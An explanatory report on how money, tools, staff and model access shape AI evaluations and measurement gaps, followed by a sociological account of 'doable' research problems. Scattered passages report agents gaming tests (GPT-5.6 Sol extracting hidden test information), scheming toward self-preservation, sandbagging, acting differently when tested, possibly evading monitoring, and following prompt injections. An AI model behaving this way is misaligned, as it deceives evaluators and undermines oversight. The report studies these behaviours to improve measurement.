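# How resource constraints and available tools shape which AI capabilities and risks get measured

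## What an AI evaluation consists of and what it needs

An AI evaluation is a planned test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what effects it has when people use it. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, governments run them to judge risks, and buyers consult the results when they choose a product. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that highly consequential decisions about releasing models rest partly on such tests. They also find that pre-release tests often fail to predict how a system behaves in the real world.

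An AI evaluation needs money, computing power, software, specialist staff, time, access to the model and, in many cases, permission to publish. An evaluator who lacks one of these may drop a test, substitute a less demanding one, or run the right test on too small a scale. Any of these outcomes can leave a measurement gap, meaning a capability or risk that matters to a decision but that nobody has adequately measured.

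### Who evaluates

Developers test their own models and publish some of the results, as in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 system card*, which covers the company's safety work on one model family before release. Government institutes test models and write guidance. Nine countries and the European Union cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which produced *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The non-profit METR evaluates models before release, reviews developers' risk reports and probes their internal monitoring for weaknesses. Academics develop methods and criticise existing ones. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), for example, draws on its researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents. Paid contractors write, check or attempt tasks, usually for one of the other groups.

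A third-party evaluator is anyone who evaluates a model from outside the company that built it. The International Network expects these evaluators will often be short of resources.

### From a question to a set of tasks

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether an AI agent, a model that acts over many steps using tools, can fix faulty software. One real bug comes from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, which once accepted usernames that ended in an invisible line break. The rule for checking names ended in a dollar sign, which in the Python programming language matches either the end of a text or the spot just before a final line break. The fix replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the true end.

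The International Network advises evaluators to first decide why they are testing, then define exactly what they want to measure, and then justify the claim that their tasks measure it. For example, "can repair software" might mean fixing one fault that has already been described, or it might mean doing the work of a maintainer, the person responsible for a project, who decides which faults matter and keeps the code readable. The first is far easier to test. Choosing between them takes little money but requires people who know both the field and the decision the result will inform. For a question about misuse, that includes people who understand how an attacker would work.

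The evaluator then needs tasks. These often come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that evaluators reuse to compare models. The Django fault is from a benchmark called SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents its construction and flaws in unusual detail. SWE-bench uses resolved fault reports from 12 public Python projects, together with human programmers' repairs. Each task has two sets of tests. One set fails on the faulty code and passes once the fault is fixed. For Django, such a test could submit a name with a trailing line break and require that it be rejected. The other set checks that the repair has not broken anything else. The agent sees the fault report and the code, but not the tests.

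The raw material for SWE-bench was free, but making it usable required extensive review. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in all, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It later audited 138 of the 500 that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they still found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a function's name, and others checked for features that nobody had requested. Because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, the percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other tasks were sound, roughly 82 of the 500, about a sixth, were faulty.

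Public material has a second drawback, because developers also train models on it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the Django repair when OpenAI's testers gave it only the task's identification code. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommends that other developers stop too. Privately written tasks reduce the problem but require more expert labour.

Tasks outside ordinary software can take longer to finalize because nobody has written tests for them yet. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) describes under-specified tasks on which an agent's answer differed from the scientist's for arguably valid reasons. The researchers had to revise both the instructions and the scoring criteria after seeing results. They advise against restricting a task just to make scoring easier, because that makes the task less realistic.

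### Running the agent and getting its best work

A language model on its own only takes in and produces text or similar data. It needs a scaffold to repair Django. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold passes the fault report to the model, then runs the commands the model writes and returns their output until the model submits a repair or uses up its token budget. The token budget is the maximum amount of text, counted in word fragments, that the model may read and write in one attempt.

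The evaluator therefore measures the model and the scaffold together, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a restrictive scaffold can artificially limit the score. The test environment can also affect the score. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Claude's developer, Anthropic, recommends starting each attempt in a clean environment. In some internal tests, Claude had gained an unfair advantage by examining the project history from earlier attempts. Keeping attempts separate requires engineers, software and computing power.

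One attempt per task is rarely enough, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that every attempt succeeds is *p*^*k*. An agent with a 75% success rate has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but only a 42% chance of three successes. The first figure is useful to someone who can discard failed attempts, and the second is useful to someone who needs every attempt to work. Estimating either figure requires repeated runs. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports running a benchmark of 89 tasks three times for every combination of agent, model and reasoning setting, or 267 runs per combination. In another part of the work, the budget determined how many batches and repetitions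 were possible.

A failed repair might mean that the model cannot do the task, or that something else got in its way. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. In a set of example guidelines, METR (2024) separates failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy general fix. The scaffold cuts off half of the fault report, say, or the agent submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget unspent.
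- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may avoid mistakes and then run out of tokens.

The evaluator works through these on a practice set of tasks, improving the scaffold or training the model further, and then runs the agent on a separate test set. The evaluator still repairs any spurious failures found there, but leaves real ones alone. METR called the scheme informed guesswork and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with it. Still, the scheme shows that elicitation needs skilled staff to read failed attempts one by one, computing power for the reruns, and enough access to adjust the model itself.

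A score can greatly understate a model's ability when nobody has time to investigate the failures. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. One of its researchers then found over-strict scoring, ambiguous instructions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. After fixes to the test and a switch to a less constrained scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because Anthropic changed several things at once, the increase doesn't show how much the scaffold contributed.

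### Scoring and comparing with people

For the Django repair, a program runs the hidden tests and records a pass or a fail. This is called automatic scoring because no human judgement is involved in the marking. Anthropic describes it as fast, cheap and repeatable, and says its main weakness is that it can reject valid answers the test writer did not expect. A second AI model can judge more open-ended work, but this costs more, and somebody must first compare the model's marks with those of human experts. Experts give the most trusted marks, but they are slow. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three experienced engineers compared pairs of evaluation plans and their accompanying code. After two hours of training, they averaged 68 minutes per case, so one person would need about 45 hours for the study's 40 cases.

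Automatic tests can pass code that a project would not accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), researchers had AI-written repairs reviewed by maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions and would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that had passed the tests. METR does not regard this as a fixed limit on ability, since the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. Tests can also reject correct repairs, as OpenAI's audit found, so it is hard to know in advance whether a test score is too high or too low.

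Agents can also exploit the scoring. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes extracted hidden information about the tests instead of solving the task. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement. Even with automatic scoring, someone had to judge which attempts were honest.

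A time horizon requires a human baseline, which measures how people do on the same task and is used to interpret the model's score. The Django task comes with a human repair, which proves that a solution exists but doesn't show how long a competent programmer new to the code would need to find it. To learn that, the evaluator has to recruit programmers, pay for their hours and give them the same information as the agent. This expense can affect which tasks evaluators choose. In a passage quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, METR explains that very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because this keeps down the expected cost of human baselines. A single mistake often matters more in real work than in these tasks.

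### Reporting the result

A useful report gives the score along with the model version, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and method of scoring. METR's guidelines add a written explanation of each imperfect run and a statement that the evaluators know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Documenting all of this takes staff time after the tests have been run.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so readers can rarely check a score against one from another party. Resources are among the worst-documented aspects of evaluations. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) graded 20 evaluation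 reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they described each aspect. The average was 0.35 for access and resources, which include computing power, time and funding, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. When a model scores low, readers often can't tell whether the model is weak or the test had too few resources.

Third parties may also need permission to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the public account. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. It also says readers should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

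### Ability, tendency and effect

The Django example is a capability test of whether the agent can make the repair. Evaluators can ask two other questions about the same agent, and each requires a different mix of inputs.

A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as tampering with tests or concealing a failure. Pushing the model for the highest score can distort the result, because the wording of instructions can change how often a model cheats, as METR believes happened in its own tests. The setting also has to resemble ordinary use, and Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise tests and behave differently in them. Access matters more than it does for capability evaluations. METR focused on the capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it considered the more important limit on catastrophic risk at the time. It warned that a future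 model might appear better behaved only because it had learned to evade monitoring, and that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. An evaluator with only paid access to the finished model could not rule it out, however large its budget.

Measuring how AI affects people and society requires studying people. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI help, so it needs participants, supervision and time. Field tests and studies of real use need a working deployment and, often, data that only the developer or its customers hold. Bengio and colleagues describe one experiment in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A larger benchmark of the same kind might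 not have exposed the difference.

Software repair has public bug reports and ready-made tests, and a program can score the results. These advantages are enough to explain why it is popular with evaluators. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, suggests that automated benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. But the International Network warns that deciding to automate scoring can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can readily score. This raises the question of whether evaluators test the capabilities and risks that matter most, or those that their money, tools, staff and access make it possible to test.

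## What counts as a measurement gap, and where surveys have found them

Nobody tests everything, so an untested capability is a measurement gap only if it matters to a decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the capabilities and behaviours that are relevant in a given setting from those that evaluation has adequately characterised. The gap consists of the relevant ones that evaluation has not adequately characterised.

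Relevance depends on the decision. A company choosing a model to summarise its meetings doesn't need to know whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, but a regulator assessing the same model does. The decision also affects what counts as adequate. A pass rate from a simulated office may be enough to choose between two models, but not to let either send payments without supervision.

Regulators usually work from a list of risks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies its AI Act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess such risks. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* that the Act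 does not specify which technical tests provide meaningful evidence about these risks.

### Omission, substitution and understatement

An omission is a gap in which nobody tests a capability or risk at all. For example, an AI agent can process only a limited amount of text at once, so its software periodically condenses the earlier part of a long session into a summary. The summary may drop a safety instruction such as "confirm before acting". In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) describe real incidents in which agents then took destructive actions against their users' explicit wishes. None of the 40 benchmarks they reviewed tests whether agents lose safety instructions in this way.

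In a substitution, a test that takes fewer resources replaces the one that is needed. The ToolEmu benchmark checks whether agents misuse tools such as email and banking software, but a language model simulates the tools. An evaluation takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours with real tools in an isolated environment. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it flagged to be real risks, so nearly a third were false alarms. The simulation may be acceptable for a first screening, but it is a weak replacement for the slower test when deciding whether to connect an agent to a live bank account.

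An understatement is a gap in which evaluators test the right thing with too few resources, so the score comes out too low. This is falsely reassuring when the score measures something dangerous. In one experiment that Li and colleagues cite, researchers measured how often agents schemed, meaning they pursued aims such as self-preservation against their operators' wishes. The rate was 59% in one setting and fell to 3% when the researchers removed a single tool. An evaluator who never supplied that tool would have concluded that the agent almost never schemes.

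Whether a test leaves a measurement gap can depend on the decision it informs. Testing an agent with only a few tools is appropriate if a company plans to give it only those tools. If the company plans to give it full control of a computer, the same test may greatly underestimate what the agent can do.

### Why a count of benchmarks is not enough

One benchmark may be enough to measure a risk reasonably well. RepliBench, for example, tests whether an agent could copy itself to other computers without human help. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families, covering stealing the model's own files, obtaining computing power and staying active on a new machine. Someone who counted benchmarks devoted to self-replication would find very few and might wrongly conclude that nobody had examined the risk closely.

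A risk covered by many benchmarks can still have a large measurement gap. Li and colleagues found seven benchmarks that deal primarily with agents' memory. The six devoted entirely to it all test attacks that plant harmful material where the agent will retrieve it, and all six run in isolated test environments. An agent can also lose safety instructions in a summary without any attacker, and ten more benchmarks of the same kind would not test for this.

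Benchmarks for the same risk can also give conflicting results, so a buyer's impression of a model can depend on which one they consult. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. When Li and colleagues ran both, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the hidden instructions in essentially all of the AgentDojo cases and in none of the 50 InjecAgent cases.

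The researchers also compared the rankings of models on four benchmarks, these two plus one on harmful requests and one on breaking rules to meet a performance target. Kendall's W, a statistic that is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was 0.10, no better than chance. This is weaker evidence of inconsistent measurement than it appears, because ten of the 11 models in the calculation scored exactly zero on InjecAgent, which could therefore hardly rank them, and because the four benchmarks cover three different risks, on which a model might really perform differently. The comparison does show that a good result on one risk is a poor guide to results on the others.

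### Known risks and simple scores

The broadest survey of safety benchmarks looked at both what they search for and how they score it. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them, defining AI safety widely as any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They sorted the benchmarks with a grid from risk management, which asks whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it:

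- 170 benchmarks, or 81%, test for risks that people already know and understand, using triggers chosen in advance. A typical example is a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.
- 33 look for new versions of anticipated risks, for instance by automatically varying the wording of a prompt.
- Five deal with problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but seldom treated as safety issues, such as poor performance on data unlike the training data.
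- Two look for risks that nobody had foreseen.

Some of this imbalance is unavoidable because benchmark writers have to decide beforehand what to look for. Open-ended probing by experts and monitoring after release are better at finding surprises, but a survey of benchmarks doesn't include either method. Yu and colleagues reply that benchmarks can do more than they do now, and cite work in which tests written by language models revealed unexpected behaviour. Still, the 81% is better read as a warning about relying on benchmarks alone than as the share of effort that has gone to the wrong risks.

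The weaknesses in scoring are harder to excuse. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only measure is the proportion of cases that a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Most (143, or 68%) test a single exchange with the model, although people often use chatbots over long conversations.

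A pass rate can be a substitution, because it takes the place of an estimate of harm. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused similar shares of test requests about self-harm (97.8%) and hate or toxicity (95.1%). In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05% of requests concerned self-harm and 0.14% concerned hate or toxicity. Multiplying these shares by the rates at which the model failed to refuse gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 69 per million for hate or toxicity, a sixfold difference. This estimate leaves out how bad each response would be, which could matter more than the number of responses for self-harm.

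The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative. An error of a few percentage points would not change the overall finding, but a different definition of a "known" risk might.

### What developers report about social impacts

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied which tests developers run and publish, which a list of benchmarks doesn't show. They covered seven effects on people and society, and collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, mostly papers and leaderboards by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3. A 0 meant that the source contained nothing on the subject, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail for a reader to understand the result.

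Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, against 2.64 for third parties. The method favours third parties, because Reuel and colleagues searched for third-party work on each impact and, leaderboards aside, kept only peer-reviewed papers. They counted a developer's release report even when it didn't mention an impact. The gap therefore shows how little developers disclose at release, but it doesn't measure how much better third parties are at testing.

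The study gives average scores for release reports by quarter. Weighted by the number of models, they work out as follows:

| Social impact | All 186 reports | 2022 (17 reports) | January–September 2025 (47 reports) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 0.91 | 1.12 | 0.81 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
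| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 1.71 | 0.23 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Conditions of data and moderation workers | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.06 |

Environmental reporting fell furthest. It went from 1.71 in 2022 to 0.58 in 2023 and 0.65 in 2024, then dropped to 0.23. The mix of developers changed over those years, which could account for some of the fall. But the researchers also found that reporting became less frequent and less detailed across successive releases from the same companies. Meta, for example, described its bias tests well for its early language models but only vaguely for its most recent one.

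To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025. One said companies had stopped reporting on the environment because it had become "a touchy subject" and they did not want to look bad. Another said their company played down bias because of the political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content is covered better partly because an offensive answer can embarrass a company and because it is easier to define and measure.

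Others described practical obstacles. One called designing new evaluation methods incredibly time-consuming, and another mentioned a lack of research staff. Some suppliers of computing power won't disclose where their data centres are, so it is hard to work out the environmental impact of the electricity used. For privacy and the treatment of workers, the researchers think reliable methods often don't exist. That explanation fits environmental costs less well, since several developers had once reported them in detail.

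A low score in this study means that a developer published little, though it may have tested a lot. For example, a company may have measured its energy use carefully but kept the figure private, which leaves a measurement gap for regulators and customers but not for its own managers. Outsiders can partly make up for this by testing a model for bias or harmful content themselves, but they cannot find out how much computing power a developer used or what it paid its data workers unless the developer tells them. Only 8% of release reports included any information about those workers.

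### Dangerous capabilities and loss of control

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, checked 194,955 benchmark questions against the 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that the EU's code lists as risks. They first compared a language model's labels with those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions, then had the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the full set. Agreement with the experts was good, at 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

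No question tested whether a model could carry out AI research and development, and none covered evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement, or colluding or clashing with other AI systems. Offensive hacking had 31 questions, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had 17.

These figures come from only six benchmarks:

- MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects
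- BBQ, a test of social bias
- CommonsenseQA, on everyday reasoning
- Big-Bench Hard, a set of tasks that earlier models found difficult
- TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions written by experts

MMLU, an exam benchmark, and BBQ, a bias test, supply 89% of the questions. Neither shows whether a model can copy itself to another server, because testing that requires the model to attempt it with tools.

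Prandi and colleagues chose the six tests after reviewing what five large developers reported using. They excluded coding tests because they saw little direct connection with safety, yet programming skill is surely relevant to whether a model could do AI research. They also left out a biosecurity test from SecureBio, although their review had found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. Their selection therefore partly explains why there are almost no questions on biological weapons.

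The researchers acknowledge that their sample is not exhaustive and that companies commission confidential tests from groups such as METR. They say they wanted to compare the code with the evidence that developers most commonly cite in public. The study convincingly shows that a company that offered only these six scores would have revealed almost nothing about loss of control, but this does not mean that nobody tests for it.

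Specialised benchmarks cover much of what the six leave out. Besides RepliBench, the review by Li and colleagues includes SHADE-Arena, which is directly relevant to evading oversight because an agent has to complete a hidden harmful task while a monitor watches it. ColludeBench tests for secret cooperation between agents in settings such as auctions and price-setting. The review excludes benchmarks that measure ability without safety, so it can't show whether anyone tests AI research skills. Tests do exist for at least some of these skills. CORE-Bench, for example, covers reproducing published results.

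Li and colleagues report much better coverage. They searched the literature up to March 2026 for benchmarks that test whether agents behave safely when they can act. Of their ten categories of risk, nine had at least three benchmarks devoted to them. For example, nine benchmarks focused on interactions between several agents, and six on autonomy and control. None focused mainly on the tenth category, robustness, though seven touched on it. Robustness includes whether an agent behaves consistently when a user rephrases the same request.

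The two surveys are compatible because they sampled different things at different times. Li and colleagues found two agent safety benchmarks from 2023 and 40 by early 2026. Those that examine an agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown, appeared only in 2025 and 2026. *Bench-2-CoP* sampled general question sets just as the specialised field was growing quickly. By September 2026, Emmerson and colleagues could assemble 19 public benchmarks that together addressed all four of the EU's systemic risks. They ran these benchmarks on 18 models, but warn that coverage is still uneven, some harms may be missing, and adding more will take additional resources.

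A benchmark for each risk removes the most obvious omissions, but the tests are often limited. Of the 40 benchmarks in the agent review, 34 run in simplified isolated environments and only five in more realistic or live ones. In 26, the agent gets a restricted set of tools, which makes it hard to tell whether a well-behaved agent is safe or merely lacks the means to do harm. Twenty-four measure safety without checking whether the agent is still useful, so an agent that refused every request could get a perfect score. Some former omissions may therefore have become substitutions or understatements. The coverage ratings rest mainly on one author's judgement. Three language models flagged entries for a second look, but Li and colleagues do not consider this equivalent to independent human coding.

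### The gap between test results and real use

Even when a risk has a suitable benchmark and a published score, the score may mislead. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how AI systems perform in pre-release tests and in the real world. The term is narrower than "measurement gap" because it applies only where a test exists.

Some benchmarks do not measure what their names suggest. A model can often reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score. Scores can also be too low when a model performs worse in an evaluation than elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging and have observed in experiments. More computing power or a larger staff would not necessarily correct this.

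In other cases, the test is valid for what it covers, but real use reveals failures it missed. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. Testers also cannot foresee everything users will try. For example, researchers found that rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense could get around a model's safety training.

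Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard gives some idea of how much such variations matter. They reworded benchmark questions and placed them in simulated work settings, then compared each model's average safety score with a score based on its worst response to each question. The worst-case scores were 14 to 37 points lower. Some of the drop may come from changes in meaning, since a human reviewer judged that only 83% of a sample of rewritten questions still tested the original harm. Still, passing on the original wording is weak evidence about how a model will respond to the same request in another form.

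More realistic tests may also reveal more failures. OpenAgentSafety, which gives agents real tools in isolated environments, reports unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of the tasks where safety was at stake, even when the user asked for nothing harmful. ToolEmu, which simulates its tools, reports failures 23.9% of the time. Li and colleagues see this difference as evidence that simplified environments make agents look safer. The evidence is weak because the benchmarks use different tasks and the ToolEmu figure is for the safest agent it tested. A proper comparison would run the same agents on the same tasks in both kinds of environment.

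Red-teaming, in which expert evaluators act as attackers, has limits too. Evaluators can adapt their methods to the system, which a fixed benchmark does not allow, but Bengio and colleagues caution that faults often escape red teams, especially those with limited access or resources. If a small team finds nothing after a few days, the risk may be low or the search may have been too short.

### What the surveys cannot show

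All these surveys depend on published results. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations by developers and groups such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute because these covered subjects outside the seven impacts they studied, such as biosecurity. *Bench-2-CoP* could not include confidential tests. An empty cell in a survey may therefore mean that nobody has run the test, that somebody ran it but kept the result private, or that the researchers missed it.

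The gaps a survey finds also depend on its list of risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) notes that there are now dozens of such lists. The largest collection, the MIT AI Risk Repository, includes many hundreds of risks from 74 frameworks but does not show how to measure any of them. Environmental costs are a serious gap in the study of social impacts, yet they are not among the four systemic risks in the EU's code. The *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy and the environment in 2025, but in 2026 it narrowed its scope to emerging risks at the frontier of AI. A survey based on the 2026 edition would therefore miss any gap in environmental reporting.

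Even with an agreed list of risks, researchers must decide which tests count towards each one. Prandi and colleagues treat factual errors and social bias as components of harmful manipulation. On that basis, they report that 88% of their questions relate to manipulation, which would make it by far the best-covered of the four systemic risks. Only 642 of the nearly 195,000 questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive anyone, and counting those alone would reduce the coverage to 0.3%.

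Finally, the surveys do not show how far resources explain the gaps, because none compares evaluators who had more money, staff or access with similar evaluators who had less. The interviews by Reuel and colleagues come closest to explaining them, but they record only what ten people believed, and few developers outside Europe and North America responded. One interviewee supposed that non-profits evaluate less widely because they have fewer resources, but in the same study, non-profit and academic developers reported more on environmental costs than others did.

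## Doable problems: how sociologists explain what gets studied

Surveys can show where AI evaluation has gaps, but not why. Sociologists of science have studied a similar question in laboratories, asking why researchers take up some problems and leave others alone. Baker and Dunbar, in *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science*, note that biologists designing an experiment face many decisions even when the theory is fully specified. Someone has to find materials, staff and money, and the search can change the question being studied.

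The sociologist Joan Fujimura interviewed scientists in American cancer research and observed university and company laboratories until 1986. In a 1987 paper, Fujimura argued that researchers have to turn an interesting problem into a "doable" one, and that much of this work happens away from the laboratory bench.

### Three levels of work

Fujimura, Star and Gerson (1987), in *Méthodes de recherche en sociologie des sciences*, quote the paper's definition. A problem is doable when scientists bring three levels of work into line:

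- The experiment is a set of tasks, such as isolating a gene and reading its sequence.
- The laboratory is a bundle of experiments and other tasks that share staff, equipment and a budget.
- The social world consists of the other laboratories, colleagues, sponsors and suppliers who work on the same family of problems.

A project can fail at any level. The experiment may work in principle but require a skill that nobody in the laboratory has, or a capable laboratory may find no sponsor. In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), Fujimura restated the levels as three conditions. Scientists must be able to investigate the question with existing techniques, laboratories must already have the resources or be able to import them fairly easily, and the answer must satisfy an audience that matters.

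One of Fujimura's cases is a laboratory that studied how radiation makes cells in a dish become cancerous. In the early 1980s, many biologists became excited about oncogenes, genes that can turn a normal cell cancerous. The head of the laboratory wanted to know whether radiation mutates or moves the normal genes from which oncogenes arise. A second hypothesis was that radiation damage makes it easier for a virus's cancer gene to insert itself into the cell's DNA.

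Testing either idea required recombinant DNA techniques, which cut, join and copy pieces of DNA. The head of the laboratory sent a graduate student to learn them at a nearby laboratory. This training gave the laboratory the skill it needed for the experiment and a new line of research without a large investment. It also connected both scientists to a subject that sponsors and journals wanted. The research question changed from what radiation does to cells to what it does to particular genes.

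Fujimura calls this kind of work articulation, a term from the sociologist Anselm Strauss, who applied it to medicine as well as science. It includes planning, coordinating, checking progress and adjusting when something goes wrong. Most of it is mundane, like applying for a grant or finding a supplier. When articulation fails, the experiment stops, and the researchers have to work out why and try something else. Fujimura found that scientists with plentiful resources coped more easily with surprises, while those with scarce resources had to reorganise their work, which also changed the structure of the problem.

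A shortage can therefore change what researchers study without stopping them. Fujimura and colleagues describe reproductive biologists who could not get the research materials they needed and so used results from one easily available laboratory species to build theories about species that were harder to obtain. In this report's terms for evaluation gaps, this is a substitution. Such substitutions can be hard to detect afterwards because scientists tend to leave the particular conditions and uncertainties of their work out of their publications.

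### How one approach spread through cancer research

A single laboratory can make a problem doable by training one student. In a 1988 paper, Fujimura asked how, within a few years, hundreds of laboratories came to find the same kind of problem doable.

Before the mid-1970s, specialists in hormones, immunity, chemicals, radiation and viruses studied cancer, but they had no tools for testing theories about it at the molecular level. Molecular biologists first joined the DNA of a simple organism to that of a complex one in 1973. By 1977 they could copy and sequence such DNA much more efficiently, though other biologists still found the techniques too difficult to use.

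Standardisation removed much of the difficulty. By 1982, researchers could buy a manual of step-by-step recipes and order enzymes and other materials by post. Machines took over some of the procedures. Separating pieces of DNA by size, for example, had once required a centrifuge and what biologists called "golden hands", so few laboratories attempted it. Once companies sold equipment for electrophoresis, which separates the pieces with an electric current, experiments that needed the technique became common. Walter Gilbert, who helped invent a method of DNA sequencing, gave the method to a student who had never done such work, and the student correctly sequenced about 1,000 units of DNA in seven months. Standard tools reduced training and failed attempts, so a laboratory could run more experiments on the same budget.

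Scientists needed the oncogene theory as well as the tools to decide which genes to examine. According to the theory, cancer begins when something turns certain normal genes into cancer genes. Its supporters claimed that it could unify earlier findings about viruses, chemicals, radiation and heredity. Fujimura calls the combination of this theory and the recombinant DNA techniques a standardised package. A scientist who adopted the package knew which gene to work on, how to manipulate it and how to interpret the result.

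The theory's supporters promoted the package energetically. J. Michael Bishop, a leading tumour virologist, proposed oncogene problems for specialists in fields from epidemiology to evolution in a 1983 review. Researchers also gave away their probes, pieces of DNA used to find a particular gene. One laboratory had a technician making and posting probes full-time until it gave its stock to a non-profit repository.

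Different groups accepted the package for different reasons. Tumour virologists had spent years on a heavily funded government programme that critics attacked for producing little of use against human cancer. Oncogenes linked their work to human disease. The director of the National Cancer Institute, the main US government funder, found oncogenes easier to explain to Congress than molecular genetics. Students expected quick publications and marketable skills.

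The result was a bandwagon, Fujimura's term for large numbers of people and organisations committing their resources to one approach. By 1984, scientists were joining mainly because others had. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) recorded 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. The NIH created the category only in 1983, so some of the increase may be relabelling. But its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research, a broader category, also grew about twelvefold between 1977 and 1987.

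Other research lost ground because the cancer institute expected little or no growth in its overall budget. Its director said some work would have to go and noted that chemotherapy research had already shrunk by about 30% in six years, though the director gave scientific reasons for that cut. A senior scientist told Fujimura that new researchers need fast results to win grants, so they avoid "the fundamental problems that are very difficult". On this account, a field can neglect a problem without anyone deciding that it is unimportant.

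Fujimura's 1988 paper covers one bandwagon in one country and leaves open whether packages of theory and methods matter as much in other scientific fashions or other countries.

### Making a tool right for a job

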